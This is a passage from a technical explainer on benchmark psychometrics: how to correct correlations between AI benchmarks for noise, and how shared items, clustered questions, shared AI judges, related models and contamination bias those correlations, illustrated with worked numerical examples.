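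Two benchmarks with a corrected correlation of 0.94 can still rank some models differently. Predicting a model's universe score on B from its exact universe score on A would produce a typical error of about a third of the standard deviation on B, or 3.3 percentage points. An error of that size matters little when comparing a weak model with a strong one, but it could reverse the order of two models that are a point apart.

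### Corrected correlations in practice

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied the multivariate method to students' writing. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two email replies. Two human raters and seven AI raters scored all 120 texts. The published variances make it possible to calculate how closely story and email scores agree before and after the removal of noise:

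| | One story and one email, same rater | Universe scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| AI raters | 0.34 | 0.81 |

In the raw scores, the two kinds of writing appear less closely related when AI raters do the marking. This difference disappears after correction, so it came from the AI raters' less consistent marks.

The same raters scored both tasks, so this calculation had to allow for dependent errors. A rater who favored a student's story might also have favored that student's email. The multivariate analysis estimates this shared preference separately. The plain attenuation formula would have counted it as agreement between the skills and given a correlation of 1.02 for the AI raters.

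These estimates are rough because they come from only 30 students and two tasks of each kind. For the delivery partial score, the AI raters' variances imply an impossible universe-score correlation of 1.04. Such values are common when reliability is low or poorly estimated. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports a set in which 70 of 100 corrected correlations were above 1 or below −1.

Correcting for item noise does not always produce a high correlation. *Exploring the measurement of psychological resilience in Chinese civil aviation pilots* reports variances of 0.279 and 0.179 for the two parts of a questionnaire, with a covariance of 0.127. The universe-score correlation is therefore 0.127 / √(0.279 × 0.179), or 0.57. The paper describes this as a high level of consistency, but the figure already excludes item noise, so adding similar questions to both parts would not raise the correlation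 between their scores above 0.57.

The correction can also account for sources of noise other than items. *Beyond classical metrics*, a review of measurement in psychophysiology, notes that multivariate designs can correct a correlation for several kinds of error at once, such as item effects and changes in a person between sessions. For AI benchmarks, prompt wordings or judges could take the place of sessions, if the data include more than one of each.

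### Items nested in benchmarks

Researchers can also put both benchmarks into a single analysis of variance, with items nested in benchmarks. In a nested design, each item belongs to only one benchmark. NCME gives the example of a school test on maps and diagrams, in which each of four passages has its own six or seven questions. For AI benchmarks, each cell of the combined response matrix is then a sum of six parts:

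score = grand mean + model effect + benchmark effect + model-by-benchmark interaction + item effect + remainder

The model effect is now a model's general strength across benchmarks. The model-by-benchmark interaction is how far the model's score on a benchmark falls above or below the score expected from its general strength and the benchmark's difficulty. If A and B are the only benchmarks, a model that scores 10 points above average on A and 4 points above average on B has a general strength of about +7, with an interaction of +3 on A and −3 on B.

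The usual version of this analysis treats the benchmarks as a random sample from a larger set, and the interactions as independent of one another and of the model effects. A model's universe scores on A and B then have only the model effect in common. Their covariance is the model variance, and the variance of each is the model variance plus the model-by-benchmark variance. This gives:

universe-score correlation = model variance / (model variance + model-by-benchmark variance)

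With a model variance of 0.012 and a model-by-benchmark variance of 0.003, for example, the correlation is 0.012 / 0.015, or 0.80.

"Model variance" has a narrower meaning here than in the analysis of a single benchmark. With one benchmark, a model's general strength and its special strength on that benchmark always appear together, so the analysis counts both as model variance. NCME's module calls this the "problem of one", in which the effects of a facet are mixed up with other effects because the data contain only one condition of that facet. Separating general strength from benchmark-specific strength requires a second benchmark.

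The nested formula also requires the universe scores to vary equally on both benchmarks. In the 0.70 example, the model variances are 0.02 and 0.01, and the nested analysis effectively replaces both with their average, 0.015. In the short-benchmark case, the covariance is 0.0133, so the formula gives 0.0133 / 0.015, or 0.89, when the universe-score correlation is 0.94.

The nested analysis gives the lower figure because it counts unequal spread as interaction. Suppose every gap of 14 points between models on A corresponds to a gap of exactly 10 points on B. The two sets of universe scores are then perfectly correlated and put the models in the same order. But strong models lead by more on A than on B, and the nested analysis counts this difference as model-by-benchmark variance. The multivariate form avoids the problem by keeping a separate variance for each benchmark. Rescaling the scores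 to make the universe-score variances equal would also solve it.

The multivariate form can also represent benchmarks on which models tend to rank in opposite orders, because a covariance can be negative, whereas the true model variance in the nested formula cannot. With more than two benchmarks, the multivariate form also gives a separate correlation for each pair. The nested formula gives a single figure for all of them, which could hide that two benchmarks agree closely and a third does not.

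### Why more items remove only one kind of interaction

Adding questions to benchmark A reduces the effect of model-by-item interaction on a model's average score, but not the effect of model-by-benchmark interaction. For example, if a model does well throughout A because the questions are multiple-choice and it is good at eliminating wrong options, it would have the same advantage on new multiple-choice questions.

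The table below shows this difference in how the observed correlation grows for two pairs of benchmarks. Both pairs have a universe-score variance of 0.015 and a remainder variance of 0.18. In the first pair, all of the universe-score variance comes from general strength, while in the second, 0.003 of it comes from model-by-benchmark interaction.

| Items in each benchmark | Correlation without model-by-benchmark variance | Correlation with model-by-benchmark variance of 0.003 |
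|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.80 |

At 20 items, the benchmarks in both pairs seem only moderately related. As the tests get longer, the first pair's correlation approaches 1, while the second pair's cannot exceed 0.80.

NCME's writing test shows the same limit with raters nested in prompts. With three prompts and a different pair of raters for each, the generalizability coefficient is 0.76. The error variance is 0.050 from writers doing better on some prompts than others, plus 0.027 from the raters. Using ten times as many raters per prompt would cut the rater variance to about 0.003 but leave the prompt variance unchanged. Without more prompts, no number of raters could raise the coefficient above 0.83.

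Similarly, only more benchmarks can average out model-by-benchmark interaction. Whether to do so depends on the claim. A model's special strength on A is part of what the benchmark measures if the claim is only about performance on A, but it is error if the claim is about reasoning in general and A is one of many acceptable reasoning benchmarks. When it counts as error, a single benchmark from the second pair in the table cannot have a generalizability coefficient above 0.80, no matter how many items it has.

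Stanford AIMS Lab makes a related distinction between isolated interactions, which are surprises on single items, and structured interactions, which follow a pattern such as a weakness on a particular type of problem. Only structured interactions help predict how a model will do on items it has not yet tried. Model-by-benchmark variance is structured, but the cause cannot be inferred from its size. The benchmarks may require different skills, or they may differ in answer format, grading or the number of questions that leaked into training data.

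### One ability on two score scales

Two benchmarks that depend on exactly the same ability can still have a universe-score correlation below 1. This happens when one is much harder than the other, because percentage scores, unlike log-odds, compress differences in ability near 0% and 100%. Lee and Harris call the curve of expected score against ability a test characteristic curve.

In this invented example, five models differ in a single ability, measured in log-odds. Every item has a difficulty of −2 on the easy test and +2 on the hard test. The scores are exact universe scores, with no noise.

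| Model | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | −1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 98% | 50% |

The easy test shows a large gap between models 1 and 2 and a small one between models 4 and 5, while the hard test shows the reverse. Both tests put the models in the same order, but the Pearson correlation between the two columns is only 0.79. Adding items would not raise the correlation, because the scores in the table contain no noise. In a nested analysis, the difference in gaps would appear as model-by-benchmark variance.

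The effect grows with the difference in difficulty between the tests. If the two tests had difficulties of −0.5 and +0.5, the correlation for the same five models would be 0.98. The effect is therefore largest when leading models solve nearly all of one benchmark's items and almost none of the other's.

Plotting one set of scores against the other can reveal the problem, because the points follow a curve instead of a straight line. Researchers can also estimate abilities on the log-odds scale before correlating them. That would restore a correlation of 1 in this example, but with real data the result depends on how well the statistical model describes the items. The curve doesn't affect rank correlations between universe scores, but noise still lowers rank correlations between observed scores, and the attenuation formula corrects for this only approximately.

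### Perfect correlation and identical capability

Spearman's 1904 paper contains an early example of a corrected correlation near 1. Three people graded 24 village schoolchildren for intelligence, and Spearman tested how well the children could distinguish sounds, lights and weights. The average correlation between the grades and the sensory tests was 0.38. Spearman first assumed all the measures were about as reliable as the gradings of common sense, and obtained a corrected correlation of 0.60.

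Spearman then treated the three senses as repeated measurements of one general sensory ability. The senses correlated with one another at only 0.25, and the gradings of intelligence correlated with one another at 0.55. Correcting the same 0.38 correlation with these lower figures gave 1.01, and other calculations averaged 1.00. By his definition of a complete correlation, this meant that whatever the gradings of intelligence had in common was also present in all the sensory tests.

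The correlation rose from 0.60 to 1.01 because the second calculation counted more of the variation as noise. If a child was good at distinguishing sounds but not weights, the second calculation treated that difference as error. The 1.01 therefore applied only to what the three senses shared, and Spearman's final estimate for the average single sense was still about 0.58. Similarly, if researchers treat a benchmark's varied subtests as interchangeable when they calculate reliability, a corrected correlation near 1 applies only to what the subtests have in common.

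Even when the definition of noise is appropriate, a universe-score correlation describes a particular population of models. Suppose that solving logic puzzles and understanding long documents are separate skills, and that A and B measure them without error. Each skill depends on how much general training a model received, plus something specific to that skill. The specific parts are unrelated and have a variance of 0.5 each. The correlation between the skills then depends on how widely the models differ in training:

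| Models compared | Variance due to general training | Correlation between the skills |
|---|---|---|
| From very small to very large | 9 | 9 / 9.5 = 0.95 |
| A narrower range | 1 | 1 / 1.5 = 0.67 |
| All with the same training | 0 | 0 |

The skills and the tests are the same in every row. In the first row, the skills are almost perfectly correlated because general training raises both, and the differences in training are large enough to hide the parts specific to each skill. If developers then trained one of the models only on logic puzzles, its score on A could rise while its score on B stayed the same. The earlier correlation of 0.95 would not have ruled this out, because none of the models in the sample had been trained that way.

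A third variable that affects both measures can also hide or reverse the correlation between them. In another group that Spearman tested, the correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination, corrected for noise, was −0.39. Age was related to the two measures in opposite directions, and adjusting for it changed the correlation to +0.41. The group was too small to trust either figure, but the example shows that a third variable can still distort a correlation after it has been corrected for noise.

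In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity by causation rather than correlation. On their account, a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test scores. So two benchmarks measure the same capability only if differences in that capability cause differences in the scores on both. We would then expect a correlation of 1, provided the score scales match. But we would also expect a correlation of 1 if the benchmarks measured different capabilities that had always increased together in the models tested so far.

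If two benchmarks have a universe-score correlation near 1, a company choosing among models similar to those in the sample could use the cheaper one, whatever the reason for the correlation. The reason matters more when a developer uses a new training method or tunes a model to do well on one of the benchmarks, because the new model may not belong to the population in which the correlation was high.

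## When the independence assumptions fail

The attenuation formula assumes that a model's errors on benchmark A are unrelated to its errors on benchmark B. The reliabilities in the formula assume that errors on different items within a benchmark are unrelated, and any estimate of the result's uncertainty assumes that the models are independent. AI benchmarks often violate all three assumptions. Depending on which one fails, the corrected correlation may be too high, too low, or about right but much less certain than it looks.

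### Questions that appear in both benchmarks

If a hard question appears in both A and B, a model that happens to know the answer gains a point on each. This shared luck makes the observed scores on the two benchmarks agree more closely than their universe scores do.

Since a model's error is the average of its remainders, multiplying the error on A by the error on B gives one product for every pair of items. Products of remainders from two different items average zero. A shared item contributes its remainder multiplied by itself, and the average of that is the remainder variance. The covariance of the observed scores therefore grows by:

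added covariance = shared items × remainder variance / (items in A × items in B)

This applies when researchers collect one answer to each shared question and count it on both benchmarks. If the model answers the question separately for each benchmark, the random variation between runs isn't shared, and the formula should include only the interaction variance.

Suppose A and B have 100 items each and share 20. Both have a model variance of 0.005 and a remainder variance of 0.18, of which 0.08 is interaction. The true correlation between their universe scores is 0.50, so the covariance is 0.0025.

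| | Covariance | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared items | 0.00250 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 20 shared items, answered afresh | 0.00266 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 20 shared items, same answers | 0.00286 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Reusing the answers raises the corrected correlation by 0.00036 / 0.005, or about 0.07, whatever the true correlation is. A true correlation of 0.95 would be estimated as 1.02, so shared items are another possible cause of correlations above 1. The bias is much smaller in long tests, because the formula divides by the product of their lengths. If two tests of 1,000 items share 200, the same proportion as here, their corrected correlation rises by less than 0.01.

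Some well-known benchmarks share many questions. MMLU is a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Its harder successor, *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), takes 6,810 of its 12,032 questions from MMLU. Another 598 come from TheoremQA and 541 from SciBench, two older collections of technical problems. All of MMLU-Pro's law, history, health and philosophy questions come from MMLU, but only 7% of its engineering questions do.

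MMLU has about 14,000 questions. With the variances above, copying every shared answer from one benchmark to the other would raise the corrected correlation by less than 0.002. The real effect should be smaller, because Wang and colleagues expanded most questions from four answer options to ten, and a model may answer the new version differently. The overlap matters more for interpreting the correlation. More than half of MMLU-Pro comes from MMLU, so close agreement between them can't be treated as agreement between two independently written tests.

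The way Wang and colleagues chose the questions creates a further dependence. They gave MMLU to eight small models and removed 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. Some questions remain partly because those models were unlucky on them. The models' errors on the reused questions therefore don't average to zero, whereas their errors on randomly drawn questions would. As a result, these models may look weaker on MMLU-Pro than equally able models that weren't used in the selection. Leaving them out of the comparison avoids the problem.

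Benchmarks can also have undisclosed overlap. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports 285 pairs of near-identical questions in a collection of English benchmarks. Many of the pairs are word-for-word copies. About 100 pairs link MMLU with SeaEval, a test of cultural knowledge, and about 100 link the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with ToolQA, a test of using software tools. About 80 more link the competition problems in MATH with MMLU. The collection includes only 275 questions from SeaEval, so roughly a third of them may duplicate questions in MMLU.

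The paper recommends removing duplicates, especially before an analysis by topic, where the question sets are smaller and the bias is larger. For a correlation, keeping each shared question in only one of the two benchmarks is enough. Generating fresh answers is a weaker remedy, since a model that has memorized a question will get it right both times.

### Questions that share a passage or template

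Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or generate many problems from one template. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to miss several of its questions. This is local dependence, an association between items that remains after accounting for the ability the test measures.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items in 10 clusters of 10. Models differ in which clusters they do well on, which contributes a model-by-cluster variance of 0.02, and the remaining variance within clusters is 0.16. A model's score averages over 10 clusters and 100 items, so its error variance is 0.02 / 10 + 0.16 / 100, or 0.0036. The usual calculation ignores the clusters and divides the sum of the two variances by 100, which gives about 0.0018.

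The missing half of the noise is counted as model variance. If the true model variance is 0.005, the observed variance of the scores is 0.005 + 0.0036, or 0.0086. Subtracting only 0.0018 leaves 0.0068, so the models appear to differ more than they do, and the benchmark appears more reliable than it is.

The attenuation formula then divides by a reliability that is too high, so it corrects too little. In the table below, B has the same structure as A but different passages, and the true universe-score correlation is 0.90. The observed correlation is 0.0045 / 0.0086, or 0.52.

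| | Ignoring clusters | Accounting for clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance | 0.0018 | 0.0036 |
| Estimated model variance | 0.0068 | 0.0050 |
| Reliability | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.66 | 0.90 |

Most of the gap comes from the choice of passages, but an analyst who ignored the clusters would conclude that A and B measure substantially different things.

Survey statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation, the design effect, which they owe to Leslie Kish. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies it to language models:

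design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × correlation within clusters

Here the correlation within clusters is 0.02 / 0.18, or 0.11, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.11, or 2. The true error variance is twice the naive estimate, and the 100 items carry about as much information as 50 independent items.

Educational researchers have known about this bias for decades. *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests IRT* (Sireci, Thissen and Wainer, 1991) warned that ignoring testlets, its term for such clusters, can seriously bias estimates of reliability. *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?* (1996) discusses a likely drop in the reliability of the SAT, the American college admission test, after the 1994 version put much more emphasis on questions about reading passages.

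Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much clusters of related questions increase the standard error of a model's benchmark score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large as when the questions were treated as independent. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage. The square of this ratio is the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the effective number of questions. DROP's design effect is about 9.3, so its questions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

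These ratios are for one model's score, and they include the chance that the sampled passages are hard for every model. When two models answer the same questions, this shared difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. Only the model-by-cluster interaction remains, so the ratio for a comparison may be smaller. Miller's second formula, for this case, takes the difference between the two models on each question and then adjusts for clusters.

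An analysis can include a term for clusters and still miss that interaction. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated clustered benchmarks and found that ignoring clusters understated the error in a language model's score by a factor of about 1.4 to 2.1. The paper's statistical model gives each cluster and each question a difficulty that is the same for all language models, so it has no term for a language model doing unusually well on a particular cluster. When Mandujano Reyes applied it to six language models and 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, the estimated error in the gap between two language models (0.0130) was almost the same as in an analysis that ignored subjects (0.0128). This similarity does not show that subjects are unimportant, because the statistical model assumes that no language model is especially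 strong in any of them.

A simple remedy is to treat each cluster as one item and use its average score. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* lists this as one of two standard remedies for testlets. In the example, the remainder variance of a cluster average is 0.02 + 0.16 / 10, or 0.036, and dividing by 10 clusters gives the correct 0.0036. The other remedy is to include the model-by-cluster interaction as a separate source of variance in the analysis. For confidence intervals, software such as *evalci* (2026) resamples whole clusters instead of single answers. Corrections based on large-sample formulas can still fail when a benchmark is small, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favors a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

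Developers who want a more reliable benchmark should write new passages rather than more questions about the old ones. Expanding the example to 1,000 items with 100 questions for each of the 10 passages would reduce the error variance only to 0.0022, while using 100 passages with 10 questions each would reduce it to 0.00036.

If A and B use some of the same passages, clusters can also make the benchmarks look too similar. Two shared passages out of 10 would add 2 × 0.02 / (10 × 10), or 0.0004, to the covariance, slightly more than the 20 shared questions did in the earlier example. A search for duplicate questions could miss this overlap, because A and B may contain different questions about the same passage.

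### A shared judge, format or run

Two benchmarks can have a common source of error even if all their questions and passages are different. Suppose the same AI judge grades both and likes some models' style better than others'. If the judge's preference has a variance of 0.001 across models and is unrelated to their ability, it adds 0.001 to the covariance between the benchmarks and to the apparent model variance on each. With a true model variance of 0.005 and a true correlation of 0.50, the corrected correlation is:

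(0.0025 + 0.001) / (0.005 + 0.001) = 0.58

Using a different judge for each benchmark reverses the bias, making the benchmarks look less alike than they are instead of more. The judges' unrelated preferences still add to both model variances but no longer to the covariance, so the corrected correlation is 0.0025 / 0.006, or 0.42. A longer test would not remove the bias with either one judge or two.

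The same algebra applies to answer formats and prompts. Desai and colleagues found that a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models much like other multiple-choice tests did, which is consistent with a shared format effect. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe a possible cause in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Many language models favor "All of the above", and it is usually the correct answer in most of the MMLU subjects the researchers checked. A model with this habit would score higher on any two benchmarks that share the pattern.

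Errors on two benchmarks can also be linked when a model is tested on both in the same session. If a wrong setting cuts off one model's long answers, that model loses points on both benchmarks, like the person in Spearman's example who is ill on the day of testing. Running the benchmarks in separate sessions and checking the settings each time makes this less likely.

To remove a judge's preference from the correlation, researchers need at least two judges who each grade both benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the variance then has seven parts instead of three, including the interaction between models and judges. The covariance between one judge's scores on A and the other judge's scores on B contains neither judge's private preference. Researchers can similarly estimate the model variance on each benchmark from the covariance between the two judges' scores on it, after removing item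 noise. In the example, this would recover the true correlation of 0.50.

This procedure would not remove a bias that all the judges share. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of position bias, where a judge prefers an answer because of where it appears in a pair. Judges with the same bias agree with one another, so an analysis of their consistency does not reveal it.

### Dependence among AI judges

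Using judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for dependence among 18 language models from six families. They reasoned that models agree on correct answers simply because there is one correct answer, so shared mistakes are better evidence of dependence.

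For each pair of models, the researchers estimated each question's difficulty from the other 16 models' failures. They used this to predict each paired model's chance of failing, then multiplied the two chances to get the number of joint failures expected if the models failed independently. Their first measure is how far actual joint failures exceed that number, with more weight on easy questions. They used the second measure, which covers only questions both models got wrong, to check whether the two chose the same wrong option more often than its general popularity would predict.

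Models from the same family often failed together, but so did some pairs from different families, including pairs among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kuai and colleagues then used three of the models as judges, on questions from other subjects. When a judge marked a model's answers as correct, it was more likely to be wrong, relative to its usual accuracy, if it shared more mistakes with that model. This bias had a correlation of 0.51 with the first measure of shared mistakes and 0.52 with the second. On MATH-500, a set of math problems without answer options, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.46. The plain correlation between two models' right and wrong answers, which researchers might have used instead, was almost unrelated to this bias on the first set of questions, at 0.06.

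This kind of error inflates the scores of models that resemble the judge, so it could raise the correlation between any two benchmarks that use that judge. Switching to a second judge with the same blind spots might not remove it.

Kuai and colleagues suggest giving less weight to judges that share mistakes with one another or with the model they are grading. This raised the accuracy of a panel of three judges from 84.7% under majority voting to 88.2%, but weighting the judges by accuracy alone reached 88.1%. Measures of shared mistakes are therefore more convincing as a way to choose judges for a comparison than as a way to correct their verdicts afterward.

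### Faulty questions and graders

A question with a wrong answer key penalizes models that answer it correctly. If such faults are scattered and differ between benchmarks, they act mostly as noise, and the correction can account for them. They cause more trouble if both benchmarks contain the same faulty question. Experts reviewing MMLU-Pro found 350 wrong answers and 385 otherwise unusable questions among those taken from MMLU. Any other benchmark that copied those questions without a review would have copied the faults too.

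A faulty grader can affect a model's score on every question. Truong and colleagues found that the grading software for GSM8K accepted "$7" as the answer to one question but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices in that style. They judged about 30 of the benchmark's first 100 questions invalid, over 90% of those because of grading. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before a revision of GSM8K and second from the top afterward. If two benchmarks use the same software to extract answers, a model whose answer style the software misreads will rank too low on both, and the benchmarks will agree because of that shared error rather than a shared capability.

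Truong and colleagues propose using the response matrix to find faulty questions. If a single ability determines performance, models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. Questions that correlate weakly or negatively with the rest are therefore suspicious. They applied this method to nine benchmarks and asked experts to check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws.

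The method can also flag a sound question because it requires a different ability from the rest, so it needs care in a study of whether two benchmarks measure the same thing. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics depend on the assumption that the questions measure a single ability. Automatically deleting every flagged question could make a benchmark look more uniform than the skill it was meant to cover, and could hide a real difference from another benchmark. Having experts review each flagged question reduces that risk.

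### Related models

Developers make many models from existing ones by fine-tuning a model on extra data, merging the weights of several models, or training a new model to imitate an older one (distillation). The resulting models have similar universe scores, so testing ten versions of one model provides much less evidence than testing ten unrelated models.

Related models also tend to miss the same questions. This does not bias the noise correction, because shared mistakes reduce the noise in the differences between models' scores and the estimate of that noise by the same amount. Including related models mainly makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

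The design effect indicates the size of the problem. If 200 models come from 20 families of 10, and the scores of models in the same family have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 200 models carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. If the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.70, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.76 with 200 independent models, and 0.41 to 0.86 with 24.

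The figure of 24 effective models is exact for the precision of an average score but only a guide for a correlation. A correlation depends on products of scores, which are usually less alike within families than the scores themselves. If scores are normally distributed and families account for the same share of the variance in both benchmarks and of their covariance, the within-family correlation of these products is 0.8 squared, or 0.64, which gives about 30 effective models. If the benchmarks are related differently within families than between them, neither figure is right.

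The correlation itself also depends on which model families are in the sample. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that the rank correlation between BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro ranged from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters to 0.97 within the Qwen family. A correlation computed from a leaderboard with hundreds of Qwen models would apply mainly to Qwen.

Names and documentation do not always reveal which models are related. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed tests that use the models' weights. The hidden units in a neural network have no natural order and start with random values, so similar units in two models that started separately should be in the same positions only by chance. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the pairs occupy the same positions more often than chance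 would allow. Among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. It recognized Llemma as related to the original model even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after its developers copied the original.

A second test works for models with different architectures, though its probabilities are not exact. It identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B were used in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Both tests require access to the weights, so they can't be used on most commercial models. They also classify two models as independent if their starting weights were different, even if one was distilled from the other's answers or both were trained on the same data. Kuai and colleagues' measures of shared mistakes need only the models' answers and might detect such pairs, but they cannot show where the similarity came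 from.

Once researchers know the families, they can keep one model from each or resample whole families when calculating confidence intervals. They also need enough families. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for this kind of calculation and warns that with 11 to 20 models, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Truong and colleagues, whose method also depends on a varied set of models, recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. That is a sensible starting point for estimating a correlation too, but ten organizations may be too few for a narrow confidence interval.

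### Training on material that resembles the tests

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. Its effect on the correlation depends on how much of the benchmark is affected. A few memorized questions only add to the model-item interaction, which matters less as the test gets longer. If some models have seen much of A but none of B, they score higher than expected throughout A, which usually makes the benchmarks look less alike.

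The advantage can also extend to both benchmarks. Suppose some developers train their models on thousands of practice problems in the style of A and B, and others do not. The practice helps with new questions of the same style, so it raises those models' universe scores. If it adds 0.002 to each benchmark's universe-score variance in the earlier example, and to their covariance, the universe-score correlation rises from 0.50 to 0.0045 / 0.007, or 0.64. The reliability of a 100-item test also rises, from 0.74 to 0.80, because the models now differ more.

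The attenuation formula cannot remove this effect, because it corrects only for noise and the effect reflects real differences in performance on the universe of questions. Those differences are part of the answer if the question is how models will do on more problems of this style, but they are bias if the benchmarks are supposed to measure a broader ability to reason.

Leaked questions can look the same in the data as practice on similar problems. A model that has seen a random half of both benchmarks will do better than it should on almost any selection of their items, so it looks generally stronger in the response matrix. Questions written after the models were trained would expose the leak, because the advantage would disappear, but they would not expose the effect of practice, which carries over to new questions.

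Checking the training data for copies also has limits. Kuai and colleagues note that existing methods can detect some direct leaks but are less effective for paraphrased questions. They add that agreement between models can come from independent reasoning, exposure to the same benchmark or a common origin, and that researchers cannot tell which from the agreement alone. To separate the effect of practice from the ability of interest, researchers need information from outside the response matrix, such as records of each model's training data or a comparison of the same model with and without the practice material.

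## Estimating the corrected correlation from limited data

The attenuation formula uses the reliability of each benchmark, which researchers can only estimate. Even when every independence assumption holds, an error in either estimate carries over to the corrected correlation. The error can be large when only a few dozen models have taken both benchmarks.

### Why the correction is unstable

In the earlier example of two short benchmarks, B had 30 items and a reliability of 0.60, and the corrected correlation was 0.94. Suppose researchers estimate B's reliability from 20 models. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the estimate will fall between about 0.25 and 0.75 nine times out of ten. With the observed correlation fixed at 0.70 and the reliability of A at 0.917, the results are:

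| Estimated reliability of B | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.46 |
| 0.50 | 1.03 |
| 0.60 (the true value) | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 |

Low reliability estimates distort the corrected correlation more than high ones because dividing by a number near zero gives a huge result. More than a third of such samples would give a corrected correlation above 1. In about one sample in a hundred, the estimated reliability would be zero or negative, and the formula would give no answer.

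An estimate above 1 is therefore consistent with the theory. If the universe scores on two benchmarks correlate perfectly, the corrected correlation should average close to 1 and will exceed 1 by chance in roughly half of all studies. Capping such values at 1 makes them look sensible but hides how uncertain they are. A value clearly above 1 in a large sample is more worrying, since it suggests shared errors, such as those from duplicate questions.

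### A rule that sometimes declines to correct

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni show that the correction can fail badly on real data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, and measured each training image's difficulty in two ways, by the size of the classifier's error early in training and by how much its confidence in the right answer fluctuated. Both measures change with the random seed, which determines the random parts of a training run.

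Li and Ni averaged each measure over two seeds and correlated the two measures across the roughly 500 images in each class. As mentioned earlier, 70 of the 100 correlations were impossible after Spearman's correction, and the most extreme was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and the lowest was −0.06.

The correlation and the reliabilities came from the same seeds, but Li and Ni prove that using separate seeds for each would still leave the correction with an infinite mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value), even if both estimated reliabilities are positive. The proof requires only that an estimated reliability can land in any small interval just above zero with a probability at least proportional to the interval's width, so the noise need not be normally distributed. An estimate between 0.001 and 0.002 may be a tenth as likely as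 one between 0.01 and 0.02, but it makes the squared correction ten times as large. Each tenfold step toward zero therefore adds about as much to the average as the step before, and because the steps never end, the average is infinite. In practice, the problem is serious only when reliability is low and there are few units (the things whose scores researchers correlate), because estimates near zero quickly become very rare as the number of units grows.

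Li and Ni propose a rule that first tests whether each reliability is significantly above zero, at the 10% level. If either test fails, the rule returns the observed correlation and reports that it declined to correct. If both pass, it divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which makes the correction smaller. They tested the rule on simulated data with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, and obtained these mean squared errors:

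| Units | No correction | Textbook correction, cut to between −1 and 1 | Li and Ni's rule | How often the rule declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

With 500 units, the rule more than halved the error, from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 or fewer, it made almost no difference because it almost never applied the correction. For 50 units and a true correlation of 0.8, its error was 0.42, and a method that used simulation to choose a minimum value for the reliabilities did better, with an error of 0.29.

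These results don't transfer directly to benchmarks. Li and Ni's units are training images, which number in the hundreds or thousands, while a benchmark comparison uses models as units and usually has fewer of them. But benchmarks often have reliabilities well above 0.2, because each score is an average over many items. In a simulation with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.5, the rule's error was 0.055, only slightly lower than the 0.060 without correction.

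The rule applies to the short benchmarks with models as units and items as repetitions. With 20 models, both reliabilities pass the test, and their upper bounds are about 0.949 and 0.757. The corrected correlation is then 0.70 / √(0.949 × 0.757), or 0.83. Using the true reliabilities would give 0.94. The rule is designed to undercorrect, so a result of 0.83 is not evidence that the benchmarks rank models differently.

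The upper bounds also assume that every unit is equally noisy. Benchmarks with right-or-wrong items break this assumption, because the answers of a model that scores 95% vary less than those of a model that scores 50%. In Li and Ni's simulations, large differences in noise reduced the bounds' coverage from the intended 90% to 79–84%. When noise is closely related to the score, the rule is to calculate a second bound by resampling the units and use the larger of the two.

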